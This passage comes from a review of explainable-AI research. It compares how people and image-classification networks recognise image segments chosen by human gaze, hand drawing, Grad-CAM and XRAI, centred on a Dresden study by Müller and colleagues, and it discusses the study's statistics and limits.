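Compact masks may have an advantage of their own, whatever they cover. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they updated for a workshop in 2026, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses no information about the network. If $Z$ stands for the network and the explanation method, $A$ for the map and $\tilde A$ for the blurred map, then for any given picture $X$

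$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The blurred map cannot reveal more about the network than the original did, but it got a better ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and a better ROAD score in 78 of 81. This is probably because blurring makes the removed area more compact. In photographs of birds, removing 90% of the pixels at random left retrained networks with 62% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same total area left them with only 5%.

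These tests removed the segment, and a test that keeps it could give different results. Still, by the same inequality, smoothing the XRAI maps in Dresden cannot have made the segments more informative about the network, though it may well have changed the scores. To separate content from form, Müller and colleagues suggest making an attribution method's maps look like the eye-movement maps by spreading each pixel score from Integrated Gradients over a small round area, as they had done with the points where people looked.

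## Whose segments are easier to recognise, people's or the network's?

Before the Dresden study, several groups had compared parts chosen by people with parts chosen by computation. Some tested the parts on people and others on networks, and their results conflict.

### People guessing from pieces

*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people know which parts of a picture help other people recognise it. The study used 300 ImageNet photographs, six for each of 50 familiar kinds of object, all of which three well-known networks had classified correctly. Each photograph was cut into 50 pieces along its visible edges. Online workers saw the photograph with its label and clicked on the pieces that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. Zhang and colleagues merged five workers' choices into one ranking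 per photograph. For the networks, they ranked the same pieces with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values.

Another 309 workers then played a guessing game. The pieces appeared one at a time, in the human order or one of the networks' orders, and the workers typed their guesses. Whoever needed the fewest pieces got a small bonus.

| Source of the order | Average pieces needed, easy pictures | Average pieces needed, difficult pictures | Pictures recognised within five pieces | Pictures recognised in total |
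|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 62 | 222 |
| Inception-V3 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 21 | 236 |
| VGG19 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 16 | 244 |

Only one of the three networks, Inception-ResNet-V2, produced an order that helped workers recognise pictures faster than the human order did, and mainly when the pictures were easy. Workers were faster with the network's order on 104 easy pictures and with the human order on 73. On difficult pictures, they were faster with the network's order on 26 and with the human order on 25, and the median number of pieces they needed was lower with the human order (13.9 against 15.0). The averages also cover only pictures that workers recognised. Workers were slowest with VGG19's order, but they eventually recognised the most pictures with it.

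Zhang and colleagues think that people pick the object and leave out its context. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people chose pieces of the kimonos, while the networks' top pieces also included faces and hands. A patch of patterned cloth could be a curtain, but if there is a face above it, it is probably clothing. But context doesn't always help. For a boathouse, people mostly chose the building, while the networks' top pieces tended to be sky, river and grass, which were less useful to someone guessing what the photograph showed.

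The workers who chose the pieces already knew the label, and nobody had asked them to help another person guess it. They may have left out the faces because they couldn't see how ambiguous the cloth was without them. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people may use more context than they report. If so, the segments people outline by hand show what they believe they use, which may differ from what they need.

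An order closer to the human choice wasn't more useful either. Inception-V3's first five pieces of easy pictures matched people's slightly better than Inception-ResNet-V2's did (0.89 against 0.87), but workers needed two more pieces with Inception-V3's order.

People and networks ranked the same 50 pieces, so the shape of the pieces gave neither an advantage. Most attribution methods aren't limited to a shared set of pieces, and shape may matter a great deal. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, adapted an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. They replaced the first player with an attribution method, uncovering pixels from the most to the least important, starting with 5% of the picture. About 3,200 online workers chose among several labels or asked to see more. The pictures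 showed 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal.

Lu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the visible share of the picture and used the area under the curve as the score. They then put a ResNet-50 in the workers' place, and also tried removing the most important pixels first instead of showing them first. For food, the scores were:

| Method | People, important pixels shown first | Network, important pixels shown first | Network, important pixels removed first (lower is better) |
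|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.159 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.340 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.087 |
| Random order | 0.334 | 0.136 | 0.140 |

People did best with Grad-CAM by a wide margin. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its coarse grid, which produces mostly connected regions, while the three other methods scatter their pixels. This is plausible but untested, since Grad-CAM differs from the others in more than the shape of its maps. For animals, people did almost as well with Guided Backpropagation (0.696 against 0.752 for Grad-CAM), perhaps because it traces outlines, and an animal is easier to recognise from its outline than a plate of food. The network's score for the same animals fell from 0.619 with Grad-CAM to 0.311 with Guided Backpropagation. Connected regions may therefore matter even more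 for a network that was never trained on scattered pixels than for people.

Lu and colleagues ran four automated tests, two of them with retraining, and none reproduced the human ranking of the methods exactly. One test without retraining showed the network the most important pixels first. Its ranking differed from the human one only by a swap of two neighbours, for both food and animals, which is a rank correlation of 0.9. When the most important pixels were instead removed first, the correlation was 0 for food and 0.3 for animals, and for food Grad-CAM scored worse than a random order. Lu and colleagues suspect that removing many scattered pixels works like adding noise, which is known to fool networks. The sufficiency test, which added pixels, thus predicted fairly well which method would help people recognise pictures, while the necessity test, which removed them from the same network's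 input, did not. With only four methods and a random baseline, this is weak support for the correspondence claim about rankings.

### Networks shown where people looked

The parts of an image that people choose may also give a network better evidence than the parts its own explanations highlight. In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tracked the eye movements of 25 people with no special knowledge of birds. The photographs came from a set of 11,788 covering 200 species. Participants first compared photographs of two similar species for as long as they liked. They then saw a new photograph of one of the two for three seconds and chose which species it was. Five people viewed each photograph. The researchers combined their fixations into a human attention map, spreading each fixation over a small round area and weighting it by duration.

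Rong and colleagues compared these maps with four attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, applied to a ResNet-50 that classified 85.58% of the full photographs correctly. They kept only the top 5% of pixels in every training and test picture, then trained new networks. These reached 81% accuracy with the human maps but only about 70% with the attribution methods. The advantage of the human maps shrank as more of the picture became visible. Averaged over all amounts, they scored 0.716 and Grad-CAM scored 0.706.

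The comparison game probably helped, because participants had just seen the two candidate species side by side and knew where to look. In 84.4% of the photographs, the body part they looked at longest was the one on which the two species differed most, according to the collection's descriptions. In a photograph of a black bird with a yellow head, for example, people attended more to white feathers on the wing, while the network relied more on the head.

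These numbers show that the regions people looked at contained better evidence for the species. As with ROAR, because the test involved retraining, we can't tell from it whether the attribution maps were faithful to the original network.

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did use the network being explained. They treated human attention maps as explanations and measured their fidelity both by inserting the highlighted areas step by step into a black picture and by deleting them from the full picture.

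The human maps came from the eye movements of people who viewed 144 ImageNet photographs of everyday things, such as lions and umbrellas, and either named the object or explained why the label fitted. For both a ResNet-50 and a second network, these maps scored lower than those from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. The explainers' maps scored higher than the namers', perhaps because people need only a quick look to name an object but look for everything relevant when they explain its label.

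The result was different for object detection, in which a network has to find every vehicle in a street scene. Liu and colleagues had 49 people search one set of 160 driving photographs and 27 people search another. The people's attention maps mostly scored higher on insertion than the attribution methods' maps, for both detectors tested. On deletion, the human maps did better for YOLOv5s but not for Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues discount the Faster R-CNN result because fragmented maps can distort deletion scores.

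If the detector relies on the visible parts of vehicles, anyone who looks at the vehicles will highlight the right areas, even without knowing the network. An attribution method has access to the network but can still lose information when producing its map. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole feature map, so it can highlight areas that have nothing to do with the detected vehicle. Liu and colleagues instead multiplied the gradient and feature map cell by cell, which made the attribution maps more specific but left them fragmented.

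They then used the human maps to improve the method. For a single detected object, the improved map is

$$L = G_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big(G_1 * \varphi_1\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big)\odot \varphi_2(A^k)\Big)$$

As in Grad-CAM, $y$ is the network's score and $A^k$ a feature map. $G_1$ and $G_2$ blur what follows them, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ rescale positive and negative values separately:

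$$\varphi(\theta) = \alpha^{+}\max(\theta,0) + \alpha^{-}\min(\theta,0)$$

Each blur has a width and a strength, and each $\varphi$ has two scales, so the method has eight adjustable numbers. Liu and colleagues tuned them to make the maps resemble human attention, without considering fidelity. Eight numbers are too few to store where people looked in any particular photograph. The new maps were still more faithful than those of the other methods for object detection, except on deletion for Faster R-CNN. For image classification, the same procedure made the maps more like human attention but in most cases slightly less faithful.

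Most of the gain for YOLOv5s came from blurring, which alone raised the insertion score from 0.0099 to 0.0805. The complete method reached 0.0843. As with the blurred maps of Song and colleagues, this step added no information about the network. The scores fit two explanations. Compact areas may simply score higher on the test, which would explain why human maps did better only in object detection, where the attribution maps were fragmented, and did worse in image classification, where Grad-CAM's maps were already smooth. But blurring can also make a map more accurate, just as averaging several noisy measurements gives a better estimate than any one of them. For Faster R-CNN, whether the blurred map is more faithful depends on the test, because blurring raised the insertion score from 0.056 to 0.132 but lowered the deletion score from 0.776 to 0.669 (higher is better on both here).

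Human maps are a useful minimum standard. If an attribution method's map scores lower than one made by people who have never seen the network, either the method has missed something or the score measures something other than fidelity.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether, across images, maps closer to human attention were more faithful. When they measured faithfulness by insertion, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.18 for the two detectors, and when they measured it by deletion, the correlations were slightly negative and not significant. Even the highest correlation explains only about 3% of the variance. Similarity to human attention isn't the same as interpretability, but these results give little reason to judge a single map's faithfulness by how human it looks.

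### Results that do not add up

Lu and colleagues had no segments chosen by people. The other experiments did, and they differ in almost everything else:

| Experiment | Pictures | How people chose | Who classified or detected | Whose choice worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Familiar objects | Clicked on pieces, knowing the label | People | One network's; people's beat the other two on speed |
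| Rong and colleagues | Birds | Looked, to tell two species apart | A newly trained network | People's |
| Liu and colleagues, classification | Everyday things | Looked, to name or explain the object | The explained network | The network's |
| Liu and colleagues, detection | Street scenes | Looked, to find all vehicles | The explained network | Mostly people's |

No two rows differ in only one respect. The closest pair is the two experiments on image classification by networks, which both compared eye movements with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 but got opposite results. Both results could be correct, because people may look at the best evidence in a picture, which a new network can learn to use, while Grad-CAM finds the evidence that the old network already used. Or people may be better at picking out the distinctive part of a bird when they have just compared two species. The published numbers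 aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

How closely maps of human attention match a network's depends on the type of picture and how the human attention is recorded. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) varied both in another Dresden experiment, *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, and compared the human maps with Grad-CAM's. They recorded people's spontaneous gaze, had them deliberately point at relevant areas with their gaze, and had them select areas by hand. For pictures of single objects, the areas selected by hand were most similar to Grad-CAM's. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze was the least similar. For landscapes, similarity was equally low with all three methods.

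Eye movements are an imperfect record of what people need to see to recognise a scene. People often grasp what kind of scene it is before they move their eyes. After that, they tend to look at the centre of the picture and at faces, whether or not these matter. They also look at places where something relevant might have been but wasn't. An attribution map shows no such searching, because the network processes the whole picture at once. An area that stays dark on the map contributed little to the decision, but the network processed it as thoroughly as the rest.

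### Why overlap cannot settle the matter

Many studies skip the classification step and measure how much human and computed maps overlap. They usually find only partial overlap, even with newer networks. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 in which maps became less like human attention as networks became more accurate. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues had found that the least accurate of their three networks was also the least like people.

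In their own experiment, Christian and colleagues trained four models on the same data to write captions for pictures. They recorded the models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the next word. These weights are part of the model's computation, unlike attribution maps, which someone computes afterwards. They compared the weights with the eye movements of 49 people who described either the same 200 pictures or what someone in them was paying attention to. The average correlation between two people was only about 0.25 to 0.27. Taking this as the ceiling, the models' correlation with people reached 81 to 89% of it for the two that generate text with an LSTM, an older design, and 47 to 74% for the two that use a Transformer, the design behind current language models.

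The LSTM models score almost like humans on this measure, but their attention was close to uniform, covering about 195 of the picture's 196 patches. Human attention was equivalent to between 18 and 26 patches. A nearly uniform map can score well because the study used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. Two patches that get 0.00511 and 0.00509 of the attention are ranked the same way as two that get 0.9 and 0.1. Christian and colleagues add that a diffuse map may have an advantage because it also covers the places people look at while exploring. A segment cut from such a map would depend on tiny differences in attention.

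Other measures of overlap can mislead in different ways. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, reused the bird gaze data and compared networks of three designs. Maps from one design, Vision Mamba, could overlap almost perfectly with human gaze by one measure but have almost no linear correlation with it.

Even a perfect measure of overlap would leave open why two maps differ. The wolf classifier relied on poor evidence, the snow. Liu and colleagues blame the attribution methods for their results on street scenes, and in the kimono picture people may have misjudged what they need. The overlap could be equally low in all three cases. What would differ is how well people and the network do with each other's segments:

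| Cause of low overlap | The network does better with | People do better with |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on poor evidence | Its own segments | People's segments |
| The method misrepresents a network that relies on the same parts as people | People's segments | People's segments |
| People misjudge which parts matter | Its own segments | The network's segments |

In practice the causes can combine, and masking can distort the network's results. Even without these complications, testing only people or only the network is not enough. If the network does better with its own segments, it may rely on poor evidence, or people may have misjudged what matters. If people do better with their own segments, the network or the attribution method may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested only people, and Liu and colleagues tested only networks. To tell the causes apart, people and the explained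 network have to classify the same segments, as they did in the Dresden study.

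## What happened when people and a network classified the same segments?

Müller and colleagues used 60 photographs from Places365, ten from each of six classes. Lighthouses and windmills represented objects, offices and dining rooms indoor scenes, and deserts and wheat fields landscapes. They chose similar classes within each type to make the task harder. The types differ in what identifies the class. One object is enough to recognise a lighthouse. Offices and dining rooms both have tables and chairs, so telling them apart depends on which objects occur together. In a desert, one patch of sand is about as informative as another.

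Each photograph yielded four segments, one each from gaze, drawing, Grad-CAM and XRAI. The gaze and drawing segments came from the 25 people in the group's earlier experiment on human attention. The gaze segments show where participants deliberately pointed with their eyes, not where they looked spontaneously. Müller and colleagues turned these eye movements into maps much as in the bird study, placing a spot with a 58-pixel radius on every fixation. For the drawing segments, participants drew a polygon around the most relevant area, and each pixel scored one point for every polygon that contained it.

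### Matching segments to labels

In the first experiment, 24 people who hadn't helped make the segments judged all 240 of them. In each trial, a label such as "desert" appeared for one second, followed by a segment, and the participant pressed one of two keys to indicate whether they matched. The label and segment matched in half of the trials. Participants knew that the experiment was about explainable AI, but not that half of the segments came from people.

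People made errors on 6.0% of segments from gaze, 7.1% from drawing, 9.5% from Grad-CAM and 13.2% from XRAI. But the non-matching trials, which made up half of the total, revealed little about the segments, because people did very well on them whatever the segment showed. A non-matching label could name any of the five other classes, and only one of those was similar to the correct class. Someone who sees a dark square may not recognise it as a computer monitor, but can still rule out a desert.

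Müller and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 24 new people, in which a non-matching label always named the other class of the same type. A segment of a desert now appeared after either "desert" or "wheat field", so ruling out the wrong type of scene no longer helped. The table gives the error rates, with average response times in brackets.

| Segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
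|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% (900 ms) | 6.2% (1,026 ms) | 12.9% (1,014 ms) |
| Drawing | 4.2% (828 ms) | 9.0% (995 ms) | 10.4% (947 ms) |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% (1,059 ms) | 6.0% (976 ms) | 15.0% (1,002 ms) |
| XRAI | 7.5% (947 ms) | 16.2% (1,292 ms) | 19.4% (1,088 ms) |

Grad-CAM and XRAI explained the same network, but people had trouble with Grad-CAM on objects and with XRAI on indoor scenes. For objects, they made more errors with Grad-CAM than with any other kind of segment, while XRAI didn't differ reliably from gaze or drawing. For indoor scenes, they made the most errors with XRAI and did as well with Grad-CAM as with the segments from people. The results for landscapes are less clear because, although XRAI led to more errors than gaze and drawing, Grad-CAM's error rate (15.0%) didn't differ reliably from any of the others, including XRAI's. In the first experiment, people had made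 reliably fewer errors on landscapes with Grad-CAM (11.3%) than with XRAI (17.9%).

These error rates look low because guessing gives the right answer half the time. Suppose people always answer correctly when they recognise a segment and guess when they don't. An error rate of 15.0% then means they failed to recognise 30% of the segments. By this estimate, people recognised 92% of the gaze segments of objects, 70% of the Grad-CAM segments of objects and 61% of the XRAI segments of landscapes.

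Müller and colleagues looked through the segments to explain the results. In indoor scenes, XRAI tended to select single areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair, the legs of a table, a window or a monitor that looked switched off, which are found in many rooms. Grad-CAM tended to select the dishes on a dining table, which help identify the room. In wheat fields, XRAI sometimes selected a tree. Grad-CAM tended to select the lower part of windmills, as it did with lighthouses, so the more informative top was often hidden.

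Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected both attribution methods to do worse than people's segments on indoor scenes, but Grad-CAM did not. They had also expected no differences on landscapes, because most of a landscape is equally informative, but XRAI did worse there.

The choice of images limits how far these results extend. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall buildings whose most distinctive part is at the top, so a method that favours the bottom will do badly on both. Grad-CAM might have done better on objects whose parts are all equally informative, and XRAI on rooms with one decisive object, such as the stove in a kitchen. The significance tests don't cover this uncertainty, because they treat the participants as the sample. They indicate that other people would probably respond to these 60 photographs in the same way, but not that other photographs would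 give the same result.

Each participant also saw four segments from every photograph, which may have helped more with some image types than with others. The four segments of a lighthouse were often nearly identical, while those of an office could show four different corners. Müller and colleagues used every possible order of the four kinds of segment. This evens out the effect of practice on the average for each kind, but not necessarily on the differences between image types, which are the main result. They suggest repeating the study with different people for each kind of segment, or with all segments in random order. They also suggest showing the possible labels only after the segment, since people who see the labels first know what to look for.

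### Ratings mostly agreed with performance

After the classification task, 32 of the participants rated how well each segment depicted its class, from 1 (very poorly) to 10 (very well). They saw the segments in random order, each with its correct label beside it.

| Segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 9.4 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Drawing | 9.7 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
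| XRAI | 8.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Grad-CAM did worst on objects and XRAI did worst on the other two types, the same pattern as for errors. Because the order was random, this result also makes it less likely that the blocks in the earlier experiments produced the pattern, although the raters had already seen every segment.

In other respects, the ratings were less similar to the errors. People rated indoor scenes and landscapes about equally (6.4 and 6.7 on average), but in the second experiment they made more errors on landscapes (14.4% against 9.4%). A patch of yellow ground may depict a desert well and still be hard to tell from a wheat field. People also rated XRAI's segments of objects clearly lower than those from people, but did not make clearly more errors on them in the second experiment. According to Müller and colleagues, any disadvantage of XRAI on objects came from only two photographs,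 while Grad-CAM's was fairly consistent across photographs.

A rating given with the correct answer in view measures something closer to plausibility than to interpretability. Here the two led to similar conclusions about the attribution methods, but ratings alone would not have shown that landscapes were the harder type.

### What the network recognised

The network then classified the same 240 segments. The table shows how often the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels (top-5 accuracy), with the average true class certainty in brackets.

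| Segment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 0.35 (0.047) | 0 (0.000) | 0.05 (0.007) |
| Drawing | 0.80 (0.238) | 0 (0.001) | 0.15 (0.012) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 (0.046) | 0 (0.001) | 0.15 (0.013) |
| XRAI | 0.50 (0.161) | 0 (0.002) | 0 (0.008) |

A network that spread its score evenly over all 365 classes would give each of them 0.0027. On indoor scenes, the correct label scored below that, so the network favored other classes when shown a segment of an office, for example. On landscapes, the scores were about three to five times this value but still very low. The network did well only on objects. Its top-5 accuracy on drawing segments of objects was 0.80, close to the 0.85 that Müller and colleagues report for whole photographs from Places365, though those photographs cover all 365 classes.

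The results were partly consistent with the shared-information hypothesis, that people and the network need the same visual information. Like people, the network did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on objects, and better with Grad-CAM on landscapes. Indoor scenes did not test the hypothesis at this size, because the network failed with every kind of segment. The hypothesis also implies that people's segments should work best for the network. Drawing segments worked best on objects and tied with Grad-CAM on landscapes. Gaze segments did not work best, although people classified them about as well as drawing segments.

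The self-classification hypothesis had weaker support. The network recognized segments from its own explanations, XRAI and Grad-CAM, only slightly more often than gaze segments and about half as often as drawing segments. Across all 60 photographs, its top five labels included the correct one for 10 XRAI segments, 9 Grad-CAM segments, 8 gaze segments and 19 drawing segments.

Müller and colleagues think using the same network to make and classify the segments may partly explain why Grad-CAM and XRAI beat gaze here but not in the bird study. This overlap can't explain why people's drawings did so well.

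### Three images against none

Each average covers only 20 images, so a few images can decide a ranking. Grad-CAM's 0.15 on landscapes represents three images, and XRAI's 0 represents none. A sign test measures how easily such differences could arise by luck. It counts only the images on which exactly one of two kinds of segment succeeded. If both kinds were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that succeeded. The published averages don't show how many such images there were, so for most comparisons the test gives a range of p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if both kinds were equally good).

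| Comparison | Images in the top five | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing and Grad-CAM, objects | 16 against 6 | 0.002 to 0.03 |
| Drawing and gaze, objects | 16 against 7 | 0.004 to 0.05 |
| Drawing and XRAI, objects | 16 against 10 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| XRAI and Grad-CAM, objects | 10 against 6 | 0.13 to 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM and XRAI, landscapes | 3 against 0 | 0.25 |

On objects, the drawing segments worked better than the gaze and Grad-CAM segments, and the difference is hard to attribute to chance. It is uncertain whether they also worked better than the XRAI segments. The evidence that people and the network agree about the two attribution methods is weaker still, because it rests on a difference of four images on objects and three on landscapes.

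True class certainty uses more information than top-5 accuracy. On this measure, XRAI averaged 0.161 for objects and Grad-CAM 0.046. A t-test on these averages and their published standard deviations, treating the two sets of segments as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.04. This supports the agreement on objects, although a few high scores can dominate averages like these. The same test for drawing and XRAI (0.238 against 0.161) gives a p-value of about 0.3. The network's own explanations clearly did no better than people's drawings, but it isn't clear that XRAI did worse.

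### Two different tasks

People and the network classified the same segments but did different tasks. In the second experiment, people in effect chose between two classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network had to rank the correct class in its top five out of 365, so guessing would be right 1.4% of the time. Its scores of zero on indoor scenes therefore don't show that those segments gave it no useful information.

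Comparing only the network's scores for the two classes that people had to tell apart would make the tasks more similar. In a hypothetical example, a segment with dishes on a table gets 0.0010 for "dining room", 0.0002 for "office", and higher scores for dozens of unrelated classes. It fails the top-5 test but passes this easier one, because the correct label, "dining room", scores five times as high as "office". If Grad-CAM's segments of rooms passed the easier test more often than XRAI's, people and the network would agree on indoor scenes as well; otherwise, they would agree only on the other two types.

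People also saw more detail than the network did. The network accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, so in their earlier experiment Müller and colleagues shrank the photographs to that size. This left about 2,500 pixels in a segment, compared with about 52,000 in the version that people saw. Dishes on a table may be easy to make out in the large version but hardly visible in the small one. This could partly explain why the network did so badly on rooms.

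In the earlier experiment, the Grad-CAM maps explained the correct class even when the network chose another. If the network classified a lighthouse as an oil rig, the map still showed what counted towards "lighthouse". This probably applies to the Grad-CAM segments in both studies, since they used the same photographs and share their code. If so, scoring the segments on the correct class didn't put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, but the segments didn't explain the network's actual decision for photographs it got wrong. Testing only photographs that the network classified correctly would rule out such a disadvantage and mean that the segments explained the class the network chose.

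### Larger segments change the ranking

Because the network did so badly with 5% of the picture, Müller and colleagues enlarged the segments in steps of 5%, up to half of the picture. They could do this for every Grad-CAM and XRAI segment, because both methods' maps cover the whole picture. But in some photographs, people had never looked at or marked most of the picture, so only 5 of the 20 gaze segments of objects and 12 of the 20 drawing segments could be enlarged even to 10%.

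On objects, the network did well with drawing and XRAI segments at 5% but got worse as the segments grew. With Grad-CAM segments, its performance was low at every size. For drawings, the decline may partly reflect which photographs remained at the larger sizes. All 20 photographs remained for XRAI, so the extra area itself must have caused the decline there, presumably because the surroundings of an object such as a lighthouse raise the scores of other classes.

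Indoor scenes and landscapes showed the opposite trend. For indoor scenes, XRAI overtook all other kinds of segment when segments covered about 25% of the picture, and its top-5 accuracy reached about 0.9 when they covered more than 30%. Drawing came next, and Grad-CAM was consistently below XRAI. For landscapes, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of XRAI and drawing. Drawing levelled off at around 30% of the picture, and both attribution methods had overtaken it by the time segments covered 35% or 40%.

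Whether the results support the self-classification hypothesis therefore depends on the size of the segment. At 5%, people's drawings were best on objects and no worse than the others on landscapes. At 40%, both attribution methods beat drawings on landscapes, and XRAI beat them on rooms, as the hypothesis predicts. This may be because a segment based on drawings, once it includes the parts that most participants marked, can only grow into areas that fewer of them thought relevant, whereas the attribution maps still rank the rest of the picture by its importance to the network.

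The result for rooms is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that people and the network agree on the attribution methods. People, who saw 5% of the picture, did worst with XRAI's segments of rooms. The network did best with them, but only when they covered 25% of the picture or more. XRAI can highlight several separate areas, so a larger segment may include a chair, a monitor and a window, which together may make the room much easier to recognise than any one of them alone. Seeing them together might help people just as much.

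Müller and colleagues propose to find out by uncovering photographs step by step for people too, and comparing how quickly people and the network improve. Their own eye-movement data aren't suitable because participants looked at such small areas. The test would need photographs over which people spread their attention more widely. Until someone runs it, the results for rooms aren't evidence for or against the agreement.

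### The puzzle of the gaze segments

People did almost equally well with gaze and drawing segments of objects, with error rates of 4.0% and 4.2%. For the network, the difference was 7 images against 16. Müller and colleagues think the form of the gaze segments caused this difference. A gaze segment consists of round spots that can be scattered across the picture, and each spot adds an artificial edge. People ignore these edges as long as they can see the relevant parts, but they may affect the network. This would also explain why gaze worked well for networks in earlier studies. In the bird study, people's gaze focused on a single feature, which gave compact segments, and Liu and colleagues used graded maps without sharp edges.

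Fragmentation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because gaze segments were most fragmented on indoor scenes and landscapes, while the gap between gaze and drawing was largest on objects. On indoor scenes, the network failed with both kinds of segment, and on landscapes the difference was one image against three. On objects, people's gaze had stayed within 9.1% of the picture on average, so a segment of 5% contained over half of the area anyone had looked at and can't have been very scattered. Fragmentation may still have mattered, since even a few round spots have a different outline from a tower.

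The content of the segments may also have differed more than Müller and colleagues assume. They argue that gaze and drawing segments showed similar things because they overlapped considerably. In the tables of the earlier experiment, Müller and colleagues give the share of its area that one 5% segment had in common with another:

| Segments | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
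| Gaze and drawing | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Gaze and Grad-CAM | 37% | 28% | 13% |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 53% | 31% | 6% |

On objects, gaze segments missed 40% of what the drawing segments showed, and Grad-CAM segments missed 47%. The network did about equally badly with both, classifying 7 and 6 images correctly, compared with 16 for drawings. People did as well with gaze segments as with drawings, but made more than three times as many errors with Grad-CAM segments. Which part is missing evidently matters to people. For a lighthouse, gaze segments showed the top, from which people can infer the rest, while Grad-CAM segments often showed the bottom. The network may need to see more of the whole tower, which the drawings included. If so, its errors with gaze segments would come from the missing parts rather than from the segments' edges.

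Overlap is a limited measure of how segments compare, because two segments of a landscape, such as a wheat field, can share no area and be equally good. Drawing and Grad-CAM segments of the landscapes shared 6% of their area, hardly more than the 5% expected on average for two random areas that each cover 5% of a picture. Yet the network recognised three landscapes from each type of segment, and people's error rates for the two types did not differ reliably.

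Müller and colleagues propose two follow-up tests that could help to decide between form and content: turning Integrated Gradients scores into round spots, and darkening photographs gradually. If the network did badly with the spots while people did well, the form would be responsible. This would also weaken the main conclusion, because people and the network would then disagree about explanations from an attribution method too. Their agreement on Grad-CAM and XRAI might only reflect that both methods produce connected areas. If gradual darkening ended the network's trouble with gaze, the sharp edges would be the cause; otherwise, the missing content would be the more likely cause.

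A simpler test could use the existing drawings. One could cut each drawing segment into spots that match the gaze segment for the same photograph in size and number, all inside the area that people had outlined at full size. The spots would show nothing but parts of the object, in the same form as a gaze segment. Comparing them with compact pieces of the same total area would show how much that form hurts the network's performance.

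### Image types, methods and single segments

If we treat the network's performance on a segment as a rough measure of fidelity, the Dresden results have different implications for the three versions of the correspondence claim.

The claim holds only in part for image types. Both people and the network did best on objects. But in the second experiment, people made fewer errors on rooms than on landscapes (9.4% against 14.4%), while the network recognised some landscapes but no rooms. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the low resolution and the 365 classes may explain the network's failure on rooms.

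On average, people did somewhat better with Grad-CAM than with XRAI, while the network did better with XRAI. In the second experiment, people made errors on 12.0% of Grad-CAM segments and 14.4% of XRAI segments, which isn't a reliable difference, but they were faster with Grad-CAM and rated its segments higher (7.0 against 6.3). The network had the true class in its top five for 10 images with XRAI and 9 with Grad-CAM, and its average certainty in the true class was 0.057 with XRAI and 0.020 with Grad-CAM. A developer's choice of method would therefore depend on whose averages they used. The averages differ even though people and the network agree on the better method within objects and within landscapes. Nearly all of the network's successes were on objects, where XRAI was better, so objects dominate its average, while people's average gives the other two image types their full weight.

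Müller and colleagues advise against correlating people's performance on single segments with the network's across all image types. Because of Simpson's paradox, a relation that appears in pooled data can be absent, or even reversed, within every group.

| Segment | People who recognise it | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 92% | 0.4 |
| Object 2 | 92% | 0.6 |
| Object 3 | 98% | 0.4 |
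| Object 4 | 98% | 0.6 |
| Landscape 1 | 80% | 0.0 |
| Landscape 2 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Landscape 3 | 86% | 0.0 |
| Landscape 4 | 86% | 0.2 |

The correlation between how well people recognise a segment and the network's score for it is exactly zero among the objects and also among the landscapes. Across all eight segments, however, it is 0.8, because objects are easier than landscapes for both people and the network. If reported alone, this figure would look like strong evidence that more faithful segments are more interpretable.

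Calculating the correlation separately for each type avoids the paradox, but 20 photographs per type are too few. Even if the true correlation were zero, samples of 20 would often give correlations as large as 0.4, positive or negative. Müller and colleagues therefore call for a much larger and more varied collection of segments, with people's response times, errors and ratings and the network's scores for each segment.

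## Can a segment suffice for the network and mean nothing to people?

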